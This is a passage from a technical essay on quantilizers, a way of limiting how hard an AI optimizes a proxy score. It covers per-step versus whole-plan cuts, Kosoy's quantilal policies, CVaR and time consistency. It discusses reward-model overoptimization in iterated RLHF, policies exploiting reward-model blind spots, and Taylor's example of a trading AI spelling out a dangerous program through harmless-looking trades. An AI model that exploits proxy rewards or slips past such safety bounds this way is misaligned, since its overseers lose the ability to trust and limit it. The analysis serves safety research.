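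The q^k bound can fail even when every option was possible from the start. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution and q = 0.1, so the cut keeps the top 10%. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) describes a refit that, for a normal distribution, matches the mean and variance of the scores that were kept, here about 1.755 and 0.169. The refitted distribution makes scores near 2.1 about 15.5 times as likely as before, while the cut alone would make them only 10 times as likely.

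The basic cross-entropy method also differs from a quantilizer when scores are noisy. A quantilizer ranks options by expected utility, while the cross-entropy method ranks them by the scores they happened to get. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (2013) that this favours options with a good upper quantile over options with a good average. Suppose half of the candidates always score 5, and the other half are gambles that score 10 one time in five and otherwise 0. The top tenth then consists entirely of gambles that scored 10, although a gamble averages only 2. Goschin and colleagues also offer a variant that optimizes the average.

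### Repeated rounds of reward-based training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to score well on it, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from its starting point. The reward model is a proxy, and hard optimization exploits its errors. Many developers therefore run several rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest model's replies.

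In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this helps. They ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" reward throughout. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and they ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

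In the first round, the true reward collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200, and it eventually became negative. An exact quantilizer would need a q of about 10⁻⁸⁷ to reach a divergence of 200 in a single cut. A quantilizer that cuts at every token would reach the same total over a 256-token reply, the longest the experiment allowed, by keeping about the top 46% each time.

Later rounds did better, with a smaller gap between proxy and true reward, when the researchers restarted each round from the original language model and trained the reward model on all comparisons so far. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Runs that continued from the previous round's model were much less reliable. They began each round with the divergence they had already accumulated, failed to recover after overoptimizing in the second round, and averaged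 a true reward of zero or less in the third and fourth.

Only the runs that continued from the previous model resemble repeated quantilization. Restarting from the original model is closer to redoing a single cut with a better score. Even the continued runs do not select the top q^k of options by any one score, because the reward model changes between rounds. If each round were an exact cut, the multiplier would still be at most 1/q^k. But RLHF does not make exact cuts, and its KL penalty does not cap the largest density ratio.

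New comparisons can fail to correct the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward model learns from the current policy's output. If the policy is optimized without accounting for its effect on the next reward model, it can exploit a blind spot and produce data that reinforces it. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility. The proposed remedy is to account for the policy's effect on retraining when optimizing it. Foresight reduces exploitation in this setting because it includes corrections to the score. In the ten-choice example, foresight turned a mild cut into full maximization because it included only further selection by the same score.

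Some training runs move the reference policy without collecting new judgements. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that, during long training runs for a reasoning model, the developers reset the reference policy when test scores fell or KL divergence jumped. After a reset, the penalty measures only the distance from the latest model, so the recorded divergence no longer includes the earlier drift.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, i rounds of training with resets between them and a KL penalty of strength β lead in theory to the same ideal policy as one round with strength β/i. In their experiments, however, no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. On a summarization task, resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute the gain to the path training took, which settled in regions where the reward model was more accurate.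 The algebra of repeated selection describes the policy that ideal training would reach, but real training may stop at a safer or more dangerous one.

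## What must be assumed about costs for step-by-step guarantees

The enormous worst-case multipliers of per-step quantilizers come from allowing a hidden cost to depend on the whole sequence of actions. Many real costs are simpler. If each of a broker's trades does a little damage of its own, the total damage is the sum, and a per-step quantilizer has a much better guarantee.

### Costs that add up

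Taylor proved this guarantee in 2015, in the same essay as the two-game example. Suppose the agent plays n games and no game affects another. Suppose also that the hidden cost is additive, which means that it is the sum of a separate non-negative cost c(aᵢ) for each action. Writing E_Q for an average under the per-step quantilizer and E_p for an average under the base distribution,

E_Q[total cost] = Σ E_Q[c(aᵢ)] ≤ Σ (1/q) · E_p[c(aᵢ)] = (1/q) · E_p[total cost].

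The two equalities hold because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the inequality comes from applying the one-shot bound to each game. The multiplier is therefore 1/q for any number of games. Taylor uses the term "additive cost constraint" for the requirement that an agent meet this bound for every additive cost. Taylor's version has the same base distribution and cost function in every game, but the proof also works if they differ from game to game.

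Suppose the broker places an aggressive order one time in ten, and each such order does one unit of hidden damage. Over 100 orders, the broker does 10 units of damage on average. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a proxy that scores aggressive orders higher does 100 units, ten times as much. This is within the 1/q bound, even though the quantilizer is 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the broker to place 100 aggressive orders in a row.

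Additivity also reverses the comparison between the two designs. In the earlier example with 100 normally distributed payoffs and q = 0.1, the whole-plan quantilizer has an expected total payoff of 17.5, and the per-step quantilizer has one of 175.5. If costs are additive, both have a guaranteed cost multiplier of ten. The whole-plan quantilizer stays well below that multiplier at each step, where it makes an action with a payoff of 2 only about 1.4 times as likely as under the base distribution. No agent with the same guarantee can have a higher expected payoff than the per-step quantilizer, because Taylor's optimality theorem applies to each step separately. A designer who is sure that costs are additive would therefore lose nine tenths of the available gain by quantilizing the whole plan.

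### A program written in trades

Taylor also gave a reason for doubt, using the example of a stock-trading AI that decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades in a file, writing a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and runs the file as a program after a million trades. If the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer will launch that AI.

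Each of these trades is ordinary, and the trading AI makes none of them more than twice as likely as the base distribution does. If costs were additive, the AI would therefore be at most twice as costly as random trading. But random trading would produce a given program of nearly a million bits about once in 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ attempts, and the AI produces it every time. All of the cost comes from the pattern of trades, so a sum of costs for single trades cannot represent it. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.5 would be at most twice as likely as random trading to produce the program.

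The example proves that additivity can fail, but Taylor notes that quantilizing each step independently would not lead to this outcome. In independent games the agent scores each trade by its own profit, so its purchases and sales follow the market and would spell out a working program only by an extraordinary coincidence. Taylor thought independent quantilization was usually not dangerous.

This reassurance depends on how the agent scores its trades. If the proxy utility rewards something the program would bring about, the games are no longer independent, and a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 that foresees its own later choices will write the whole program, just as it ended with the best of 1,024 options. An agent that expects the base distribution to make the later trades has much less reason to start. With 1,000 bits to go, choosing the correct bit raises its estimated chance of completing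 the program by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a tiny difference in trading profit outweighs it.

### Is there an assumption in between?

Taylor left open whether some constraint would allow independent quantilization, or something like it, while forbidding the agent that writes the program. Such a constraint would have to be less restrictive than the original, which covers every possible cost, but more restrictive than the additive one. MIRI likewise said that more research was needed on whether quantilizers, or a variant of them, could handle repeated games.

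One candidate assumption, which Taylor does not discuss, is that harm comes from small groups of actions. If the hidden cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k actions, a per-step quantilizer in independent games has an expected cost at most (1/q)ᵏ times that of the base distribution. The proof is the same as for additive costs, except that each term involves up to k density ratios instead of one. For example, if the broker does damage only by placing two aggressive orders in a row, this happens on average 0.99 times in 100 orders for the broker and 99 times for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. The ratio is 100 however long the run is. The assumption weakens as k grows, from additivity at k = 1 to no restriction at k = n.

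This gives a designer a usable bound when k is small, but it does not answer Taylor's question, because the program-writing agent also satisfies it. With q = 0.5, that agent makes any group of k trades at most 2ᵏ times as likely as before, as the bound allows. An innocent per-step quantilizer that takes the more profitable trade every minute also concentrates all its probability on one sequence of a million trades, and the base distribution gives that sequence the same probability as the malicious one. Any constraint that depends only on density ratios must therefore permit both agents or forbid both. To separate them, a designer would need to know something about which patterns can do harm, or to restrict how the agent chooses its actions.

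### When one step changes the next

The additive proof also assumes that the games are independent. At each step, it compares the quantilizer with the base distribution in the same situation. If earlier actions change the later situation, the 1/q bound holds only relative to what the trusted source would do in the situation the agent has created, which the trusted source might almost never reach itself. The density ratios of the actions that led there multiply with the ratio at the current step, so the cost at step i can reach (1/q)ⁱ times its level under the base distribution, even though the total is still a sum over steps.

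Suppose a broker's borrowing has four levels, from 0 to 3. Each day the broker either borrows more, which raises the level by one, or repays everything and returns to level 0. Level 3 is the credit limit, so trying to borrow more there leaves the level at 3. The broker chooses to borrow more with probability 0.1 at every level. Each day's proxy utility equals the level, because larger positions earn larger profits. The hidden cost occurs only on days at level 3, when a small fall in the market would ruin the firm.

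After the first few days, the level is 3 exactly when the last three decisions were all to borrow. The broker is at level 3 on one day in a thousand. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 borrows with probability 0.2, so it is at level 3 on 0.2³ = 0.8% of days, eight times as often as the broker. With q = 0.1 it borrows every day and stays at level 3, so the multiplier is 1,000. The agent is never more than ten times as likely as the broker to make a given decision in the same situation, and the cost is a simple sum over days, but the multiplier is still a hundred times the additive bound of 10.

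The multiplier is at most 1,000 because only three consecutive decisions matter. If a single irreversible move led from a safe state to a harmful one, the multiplier for reaching the harmful state would never exceed 1/q. If the agent had to climb ten levels, the multiplier could reach (1/q)¹⁰.

Small changes in behaviour can also matter a great deal if they persist. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proved that, with few exceptions, penalties on the difference between an agent's action probabilities and the base policy's cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The proof uses a good state from which the agent can move permanently into a bad one that the proxy wrongly prefers. The proxy and the true reward agree on two other states, which keeps the proxy plausible.

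In one version of this example, the base policy slips with probability 1% at each step and the optimized policy with probability 2%, and the weight on later steps declines so that a run effectively lasts about a hundred steps. The share of time in the good state, counting only the good and bad states, falls from a half to a third, but the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the good state is only about 0.004. With longer runs and proportionally smaller slip probabilities, the divergence per step approaches zero while the loss of true reward stays about the same. A penalty on the average divergence per step will therefore fail to prevent the change if the run is long enough. The theorem covers penalties of any strength and a broad family of divergences, but it concerns averages over time. In this example, the total KL divergence over the run stays near 0.13 however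 long the run becomes.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a simulator of diabetes patients. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy looks similar to it at each step, but it takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

### Limiting how often the agent reaches each state

If the agent reaches bad states too often, a designer can directly limit how often it reaches them. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives a method for finding the best policy under such a limit. It completes an earlier essay in which Kosoy extended quantilizers to finite Markov decision processes. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The borrowing example is a finite Markov decision process with four states and two actions.

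Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost also depends on the state. Each state s has a known proxy reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). The cost of a run is the average penalty over its steps, usually with less weight on later steps. Let z(s) be the state-visit distribution of the agent's policy, meaning the share of time it spends in state s, with steps weighted in the same way. Let z₀(s) be the same share for the base policy.

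The quantilal policy is the solution to a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then chooses the most harmful penalties it can while keeping the base policy's average penalty at or below 1. The agent's payoff is its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η is the designer's limit on the base policy's average hidden cost.

The adversary's best reply is simple. It finds the state whose share of time the agent has increased by the largest factor, puts a penalty of 1/z₀(s) on that state and penalizes no other. The base policy's average penalty is then exactly 1 and the agent's is z(s)/z₀(s). No other choice does more harm, because

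Σ z(s)P(s) = Σ [z(s)/z₀(s)] · z₀(s)P(s) ≤ max [z(s)/z₀(s)] · Σ z₀(s)P(s),

and the last sum is at most 1. The agent can therefore guarantee itself

Σ z(s)R(s) − η · max [z(s)/z₀(s)],

and the quantilal policy is the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible. If a policy visits a state that the base policy never visits, the adversary can put an unlimited penalty there, so the quantilal policy avoids such states altogether.

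The formula has the same form as the floor for a single choice, expected proxy utility minus k/q, with the limit η replacing k and the largest ratio of state visits replacing 1/q. The logarithm of that ratio is the max-divergence between the two state-visit distributions. The guarantee covers any non-negative cost that is a sum over states. Unlike Taylor's additive bound, it remains valid when actions change the later situation.

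### Why the best policy is not a top fraction

The borrowing example shows why no top-fraction rule describes a quantilal policy. The table compares the long-run averages of several policies with the impossible target that a top-fraction rule would set.

| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Largest ratio of state visits | Average proxy utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.11 |
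| Per-step quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 3 |
| Per-step quantilizer, q = 0.464 | 78.5% | 16.9% | 3.6% | 1% | 10 | 0.27 |
| Top tenth of states (impossible) | 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10 | 1.11 |
| Best policy with a ratio of at most 10 | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 10 | 0.66 |

Levels 1, 2 and 3 make up exactly the top tenth of the broker's days. A quantilizer that could choose its state freely would spend all its time at those levels. But an agent can only enter level 1 from level 0, and it can't stay at level 1 for a second day, so it must spend at least as many days at level 0 as at level 1. More generally, Kosoy notes that if every distribution over states were achievable, the solution would be ordinary quantilization, but the achievable distributions are a smaller set whose shape depends on the environment.

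The best achievable policy always borrows at level 0, borrows with probability 0.2 at level 1, and behaves just like the broker at levels 2 and 3. It differs most from the broker where borrowing is still harmless, and it matches the broker near the credit limit. A per-step quantilizer must use the same cut at every level, and it earns less than half as much as the best policy with the same largest ratio.

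The designer can fix the largest ratio, as in the table, or fix η and let the optimization find the ratio. Kosoy describes the two approaches as almost equivalent, since both find the best trade-offs between reward and worst-case cost. In this example, though, fixing η offers fewer choices, because no value of η makes a ratio of 10 the only best choice. If the broker's hidden costs average at most 0.01 a day, the best ratio is about 36, with an average proxy utility of 1.07 and a guaranteed value of 0.71. When η falls below 0.002, the solution jumps to permanent borrowing at the credit limit, with a ratio of 1,000. Kosoy proved that the guaranteed value never jumps, but a small error in η can change the ratio greatly, so a designer who needs a particular ratio should fix it directly.

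### Computing the policy

Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, not on the rest of the history. Such a policy is called a Markov policy. The result holds because the objective depends only on how often the agent visits each state. Given any policy, one can take its average action probabilities in each state at each time, and a policy that uses these averages visits each state as often as the original does. If the weight on later steps declines by a constant factor, there is also a quantilal policy that depends on the state alone, called a stationary policy. The same two results hold for ordinary optimal policies. Those can also be deterministic, but a quantilal policy generally has to be random.

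These results reduce the problem to finding one number for each pair of a state and an action, namely the share of time f(s, a) in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Kosoy finds these shares with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The program maximizes a guaranteed value V under four conditions:

- The shares are non-negative and add up to one.
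- The share of time in each state matches the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states.
- The share is zero in every state that the base policy never visits.
- For every other state s, V is at most the average reward minus η · z(s)/z₀(s).

Each inequality in the last condition corresponds to one of the adversary's possible replies, a penalty on a single state. After solving for the shares, the agent takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total share for that state. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilization in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The linear program finds the policy exactly, while the algorithm in Kosoy's earlier essay approximates it to any desired accuracy.

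The program requires the environment's transition probabilities, and Kosoy left for later work the cases where the agent must learn them or cannot observe the full state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* shows how to estimate how much more often a new policy would visit each state when the environment is unknown, using only records of the old policy. In its circle example, both policies visit every point equally often, so the method can reweight each recorded step by the density ratio of a single action instead of a whole run. Such records could help a designer check a limit on state visits, but they contain no information about states that the trusted source never reached.

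### What the state has to include

Kosoy's guarantee covers Taylor's stock-trading example only if the state includes the recorded file. If the state is only the current share price, the cost is not a function of the state, so the guarantee does not apply. If the state includes the file, some states include a file that contains the dangerous program. The base policy almost never reaches those states, so an agent with a largest ratio of 10 almost never does either. But a file of a million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is too slow to be useful.

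In the extreme case, the state records the complete history. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this happens in text generation when each token is an action, because the state is all the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The ratio of visits to a state is then the density ratio of the sequence that produced it, and Kosoy's limit becomes a limit on whole sequences. The choice of state therefore determines how strong the assumption about costs is. A short state description makes the policy easy to compute and allows more optimization, but it leaves the agent free to exploit any harmful pattern that the description omits.

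A designer may also know something about the proxy that would justify a different bound. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r across the states and actions of the base policy. They then prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Here χ² (chi-squared) is the average ratio of state-action visits under the agent's policy, minus one. If the rewards depend only on the state, state visits are enough. The bound uses an average ratio instead of the largest one, and it allows the proxy to miss benefits as well as harms.

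Suppose the correlation in the borrowing example is 0.9. For the best policy with a ratio of at most 10, χ² is about 2.5, and the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of about 0.98 standard deviations. For the per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1, χ² is 999, and the theorem permits a loss of about 6 standard deviations. This approach requires the designer to know the correlation, or at least a lower limit on it, whereas Kosoy's requires a limit on the base policy's average hidden cost. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on state visits in simulated environments.

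### The starting state matters

Kosoy notes that under quantilization, the best action in a given state can depend on where the agent started, because the worst-case penalty depends on how often the base policy visits each state from that starting state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action in a given state is the same wherever the agent started.

Suppose the largest permitted ratio is 10 and a run of the borrowing example ends after three decisions. Starting from level 0, the broker reaches level 3 with probability 0.001, so the agent is allowed to reach it with probability at most 0.01. In a second run that starts at level 2 and lasts for one decision, the broker reaches level 3 with probability 0.1, so the agent is allowed to borrow with certainty. An agent that started at level 0 and has borrowed twice is also at level 2 with one decision left. Under its original plan,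 it may have to repay, while a fresh calculation from its current position would allow it to borrow.

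## Whether a whole-plan quantilizer keeps to its plan

In the borrowing example, an agent that recalculates before every decision can borrow three times in a row. It then reaches level 3 a thousand times as often as the broker, although its original plan allowed only ten times as often. This happens without any unexpected event or change in the agent's rule, because the agent applies the rule again from each new position.

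An agent is dynamically consistent if it keeps to its original plan when it applies its own decision rule again partway through. For an agent that randomizes, this means that recalculating gives the remaining actions the same probabilities as the original plan did. A whole-plan quantilizer that draws a complete plan and carries it out never recalculates, so it doesn't need to be dynamically consistent to keep to its plan. But if a designer restarts it halfway through a task, or lets it plan again each morning, and it reuses the same q, it will usually depart from its original plan.

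### Obeying, replanning and foreseeing

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. The person chooses the plan that looks best today, giving less weight to pleasures that are further away. Strotz showed that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not keep to this plan, even when everything turns out as they expected. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same to them in 1956 as in 1957, so in 1957 they still choose the plan they made in 1956.

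People who don't notice the conflict keep making plans and dropping them, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts. Those who do notice can precommit, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Otherwise they can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, rejecting every plan they know they would abandon and choosing the best of the rest.

Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar options for a learning agent, drawing on the decision theorist Edward McClennen. The agent can optimize again at every step, optimize once and keep to that plan, which they call resolute choice, or look for a compromise plan that is reasonably good from every point along the way. They favour resolute choice because repeated optimization can produce a dominated result, one worse than another the agent could have reached.

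### The second number

In Taylor's two games, the whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.125 picks a pair of numbers that sum to at least 1.5. Once the first number x is known, the second must be at least 1.5 − x, so the plan draws it from the top fraction x − 0.5 of the range. This is the top half after x = 1, the top quarter after x = 0.75 and the top 1% after x = 0.51. The fraction equals 0.125 only if x is 0.625.

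Taylor did not consider an agent that reconsiders between the games, but its behaviour follows from the geometry. A naive replanner draws its first number as planned. It then applies q = 0.125 to the remaining game alone and draws from the top eighth, whatever x was. Its first number averages 5/6 and its second 0.9375, for a total of about 1.771, compared with 1.667 under the original plan. The original plan makes a first number near 1 four times as likely as the base distribution does, and the new cut makes the second number eight times as likely. The largest density ratio is therefore 32 instead of the planned 8. If the hidden cost is 64 whenever both numbers are at least 0.875, replanning raises the expected cost from 8 to 28.

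The replanner gains little, and its result is dominated in Gilbert and Weng's sense. A whole-plan quantilizer that kept to its plan could average 1.771 with a multiplier of about 17, and even a per-step quantilizer would average 1.823 with a multiplier of 32.

If the agent foresees its replanning, its choice of first number depends on whether it tries to preserve q = 0.125 or the multiplier of 8 for the pair. It knows that the second number will come from the top eighth, so every first number has an equally good continuation. If it applies q = 0.125 to the first number, it therefore takes that number from the top eighth too and becomes a per-step quantilizer with a multiplier of 64. If it instead keeps the multiplier for the pair at 8 and follows Strotz's consistent planning, the second draw will use up the whole factor of 8. The agent then cannot favour any first number over another, so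 it has to imitate the base distribution on the first draw.

| Agent | First number | Second number | Largest density ratio | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its plan | 0.5 to 1, favouring high numbers | top fraction x − 0.5 | 8 | 1.667 |
| Replans naively | 0.5 to 1, favouring high numbers | top eighth | 32 | 1.771 |
| Foresees replanning, cuts each number at 0.125 | top eighth | top eighth | 64 | 1.875 |
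| Foresees replanning, keeps the pair's ratio at 8 | whole range | top eighth | 8 | 1.438 |

With foresight, the agent therefore loses either most of its safety or a good part of its score. To score 1.667 at a multiplier of 8, it must be bound to its plan or let the second cut vary.

Naive replanning has a larger effect over a hundred steps. In the earlier example with normally distributed payoffs and q = 0.1, the whole-plan quantilizer's expected total is 17.5. With m steps left, the next action in a top-tenth plan has an average payoff of 1.755/√m. An agent that replans before every step takes only the first action of each plan, so its expected total is the sum of these averages from m = 100 down to m = 1, which is 32.6. A quantilizer that kept to its plan could reach the same average with a multiplier of about 690. The replanner's multiplier has no upper bound below 10¹⁰⁰, because each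 new selection of the top tenth makes a sufficiently large payoff almost ten times as likely.

### A fixed quantile and a fixed threshold

Strotz says someone might care about drinking champagne next September 26 because of how far away the date is or because it is their birthday. Only a weight based on distance can upset a plan, because only the distance changes as time passes.

A fixed quantile applies to a different set of options once the first game is over. "The top eighth of what is still possible" refers to pairs of numbers before that game and to single numbers after it. A fixed threshold on the total payoff keeps the agent's criterion the same throughout. If the rule is to sample from the base distribution among pairs that sum to at least 1.5, an agent that has drawn 0.7 accepts second numbers from 0.8 upwards, as it planned to.

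This holds for any number of steps. Let E be the event that a complete plan reaches the threshold, and suppose that no plans tie at the cut. The whole-plan quantilizer is then the base distribution conditioned on E. After a history h, it chooses the remaining actions with probability

Q(rest | h) = p(rest | h, E).

An agent that reconsiders but keeps the threshold conditions on the same two facts, h and E, and gets the same answer. Its cut at that point is

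q(h) = p(E | h),

which is the probability that the trusted source would reach the threshold from there. Averaged over the histories that the source itself would produce, q(h) equals q. In the two games, for example, x − 0.5 for numbers above 0.5, and zero for the rest, averages 0.125.

When a plan involves chance events, it is a policy, and the threshold applies to its expected score. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. A policy is one number for heads and one for tails, and its expected score is their average. If the base distribution picks the two independently, the top eighth of policies is the same triangle as before. If the coin lands heads, an agent that keeps to its original plan names a number that averages 0.833, and no number is more than four times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent that reconsidered after the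 toss would choose from the top eighth of numbers and average 0.9375.

The original plan limits this agent's choice because of a number it would have named if the coin had landed tails. If hidden costs depend only on what actually happens, the agent does better to reconsider, because it scores higher and still makes no result more than eight times as likely as the base distribution does. In the two successive games, keeping to the plan protects the agent's guarantee, because a replanner there multiplies a new cut by one it has already used. After the coin toss the agent makes only one choice, so keeping to the plan only lowers its score.

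### A guarantee that holds from the start

The 1/q bound applies only to complete runs, so it does not limit what a consistent agent may do from some point onwards. After a first number of 0.51, the agent draws the second from the top 1%, which makes those numbers 100 times as likely as they would be under the base distribution. As the first number x approaches 0.5, this factor grows without limit, and the agent acts almost like a maximizer.

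The bound on the whole run still holds because the quantilizer seldom gets into this position. It chooses first numbers near 0.51 only 0.08 times as often as the base distribution does, so the factor of 100 at the second step becomes 0.08 × 100 = 8 over the whole run. A first number below 0.51 occurs once in 2,500 runs. In one run out of 16, though, the first number is below 0.625, which makes the second cut stricter than an eighth.

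This matters to an overseer who sees the first result and has to decide whether to let the agent continue. In the hundred-step example, a plan in the top tenth must total at least 12.8. If the total after 50 steps is zero, the cut for the remaining steps is about 0.035. If it is −10, the cut is about 0.0006, and from that point the agent's expected hidden cost may be up to 1,600 times the trusted source's. The agent optimizes hardest when things have gone badly. If its total is 14 with one step left, it can accept about 88% of actions.

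In the two games, a naive replanner makes no continuation from any point more than eight times as likely as the base distribution does, but its multiplier over both games is 32. This guarantee is more useful than the whole-plan quantilizer's bound over both games if the hidden cost depends on what remains of the run, and less useful if it depends on the whole run.

The threshold rule also has no instruction for accidents. If a malfunction makes the first number 0.4, no second number can bring the total to 1.5. A designer would have to add an instruction for this case, such as imitating the base distribution for the rest of the run.

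### The average of the top tail

The conflict between the two cuts is an instance of a known problem with measures of risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst fraction of cases, and investors use it to judge how bad a bad year could be. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula that averages the upper end of the scale:

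CVaR_τ(X) = m + E[max(X − m, 0)] / (1 − τ),

where m is the τ-quantile of X, the value that X stays below with probability τ. If X is the proxy utility of an option drawn from the base distribution and τ = 1 − q, this is the quantilizer's expected proxy utility. In the two games m is 1.5 and the average excess over 1.5, counting zero for pairs below it, is 0.0208. The formula gives 1.5 + 0.0208/0.125 = 1.667, as before. Research on CVaR is about losses, treatments and hazards, so its application to quantilizers here is a derivation and not a published result.

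CVaR's dual form makes the connection closer. In this form, the average of the worst fraction q is the lowest expected value an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities, if no outcome may become more than 1/q times as likely. Likewise, the average of the best fraction q is the highest expected value the agent could produce under the same limit, which is Taylor's optimality theorem for the ceiling p(a)/q.

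A small example proves that tail averages are inconsistent over time. Suppose the trusted source goes left or right with equal probability and then takes one of two equally likely actions. The example compares a quantilizer with q = 0.5 in two environments that differ only in their scores.

| Environment | Scores after left | Scores after right | Top-half average after left | Top-half average after right | Top-half average from the start |
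|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 4, 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Y | 9, 9 | 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

At the start, the agent rates Y above X, but after going either left or right it would rate X above Y. It therefore knows in advance that its preference will reverse, and money pumps rely on reversals of this kind.

The reversal disappears if the cut is allowed to move. According to a theorem that *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) discusses, today's CVaR is a weighted average of tomorrow's CVaRs, taken at different risk levels. For a quantilizer, writing T_q for the average of the top fraction q,

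T_q(U) = Σ p(h) · [q(h)/q] · T_q(h)(U | h),

where T_q(h) uses the moving cut from above. In environment Y, the whole top half lies on the left. The cut is therefore 1 after going left and 0 after going right, and the formula gives 0.5 · 2 · 9 = 9. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that this running risk level contains everything about the past that one needs to compute the CVaR of a given policy.

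*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), from research on human decision-making, compares three ways of using CVaR over time, called fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR. Each corresponds to one of the agents above.

- Fixed CVaR applies the same risk level to everything that is still to come, like the naive replanner.
- Precommitted CVaR adjusts the level as events unfold so that every later choice serves the original objective. In one of the paper's examples the level moves from 0.1 to 1 after a single step. This corresponds to a whole-plan quantilizer with a moving cut.
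- Nested CVaR applies the same level at every step, but to the next step's CVaR and not to the full range of final results. This corresponds to a per-step quantilizer that foresees its own cuts.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes time consistency as a decision-maker's assurance that their future self will voluntarily carry out their present intentions. Precommitted and nested CVaR are both time-consistent.

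The formula with moving risk levels correctly evaluates a given policy, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* proves that a popular method of using it to choose a policy can fail, however fine the calculation. The method lets the policy respond to the adversary's choice of risk levels, when the adversary should respond to the policy, so the value it computes can be higher than any policy achieves. This particular failure does not carry over to a quantilizer, which has no such adversary. The agent picks both its actions and the tail, and two maximizations can be done in either order.

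The other result, on nested measures, is an example in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018). Two policies are equally good at the start, each with a cost of 4, but after one possible event, one of them has a cost of 2 where 1 was achievable. A tail average ignores everything outside the tail, so poor instructions there don't make a plan look worse. A per-step quantilizer's plan can likewise contain poor instructions for situations that its own cuts rule out. Replacing those instructions later has no effect unless an accident puts the agent in one of those situations.

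### Which limits survive replanning

A limit on behaviour survives replanning if an agent can join any permitted beginning to any permitted continuation and stay within the limit. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced this condition in 2003 and called it rectangularity. Their theory concerns cautious people who consider a set of probability distributions and judge each choice by the worst one. A quantilizer instead uses the best distribution in the set that the ceiling permits.

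A ceiling of 8 on the density ratio for pairs of numbers is not rectangular. It allows an agent to draw its first number from the top eighth and its second from the whole range, or the reverse. Combining the selective halves of these two plans means drawing both numbers from the top eighth, as the per-step quantilizer does, and this gives a density ratio of 64, which exceeds the ceiling.

Separate ceilings for each step are rectangular, because each one applies regardless of what the agent does at the other steps. A per-step quantilizer that foresees its own cuts is therefore dynamically consistent. It can plan backwards from the last step, and it will reach the same plan again at each later step.

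Fixed step ceilings can also keep the whole run within a bound if the designer sets them low enough. Compared with a whole-plan cut, this reduces the expected payoff slightly in the two games but by more than two thirds in the hundred-step example.

Enlarging the permitted set to make it rectangular would not help. The ceiling on pairs permits extremely selective second draws after first numbers that the agent seldom picks. A rectangular set would have to permit the same second draws after first numbers that the agent picks eight times as often as the base distribution does, and no finite multiplier covers every such combination. A designer who wants both a whole-run bound and the full score therefore needs a limit that depends on some record of earlier steps. KL penalties do not have this difficulty.

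### Maximizing a quantile is a different rule

Economists also study agents that maximize a quantile, which are not quantilizers despite the similar name. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, defines a τ-quantile maximizer as someone who picks the option whose possible results have the highest τ-quantile. This person compares the options' medians when τ = 0.5, their worst possible results when τ = 0, and their best possible results when τ = 1.

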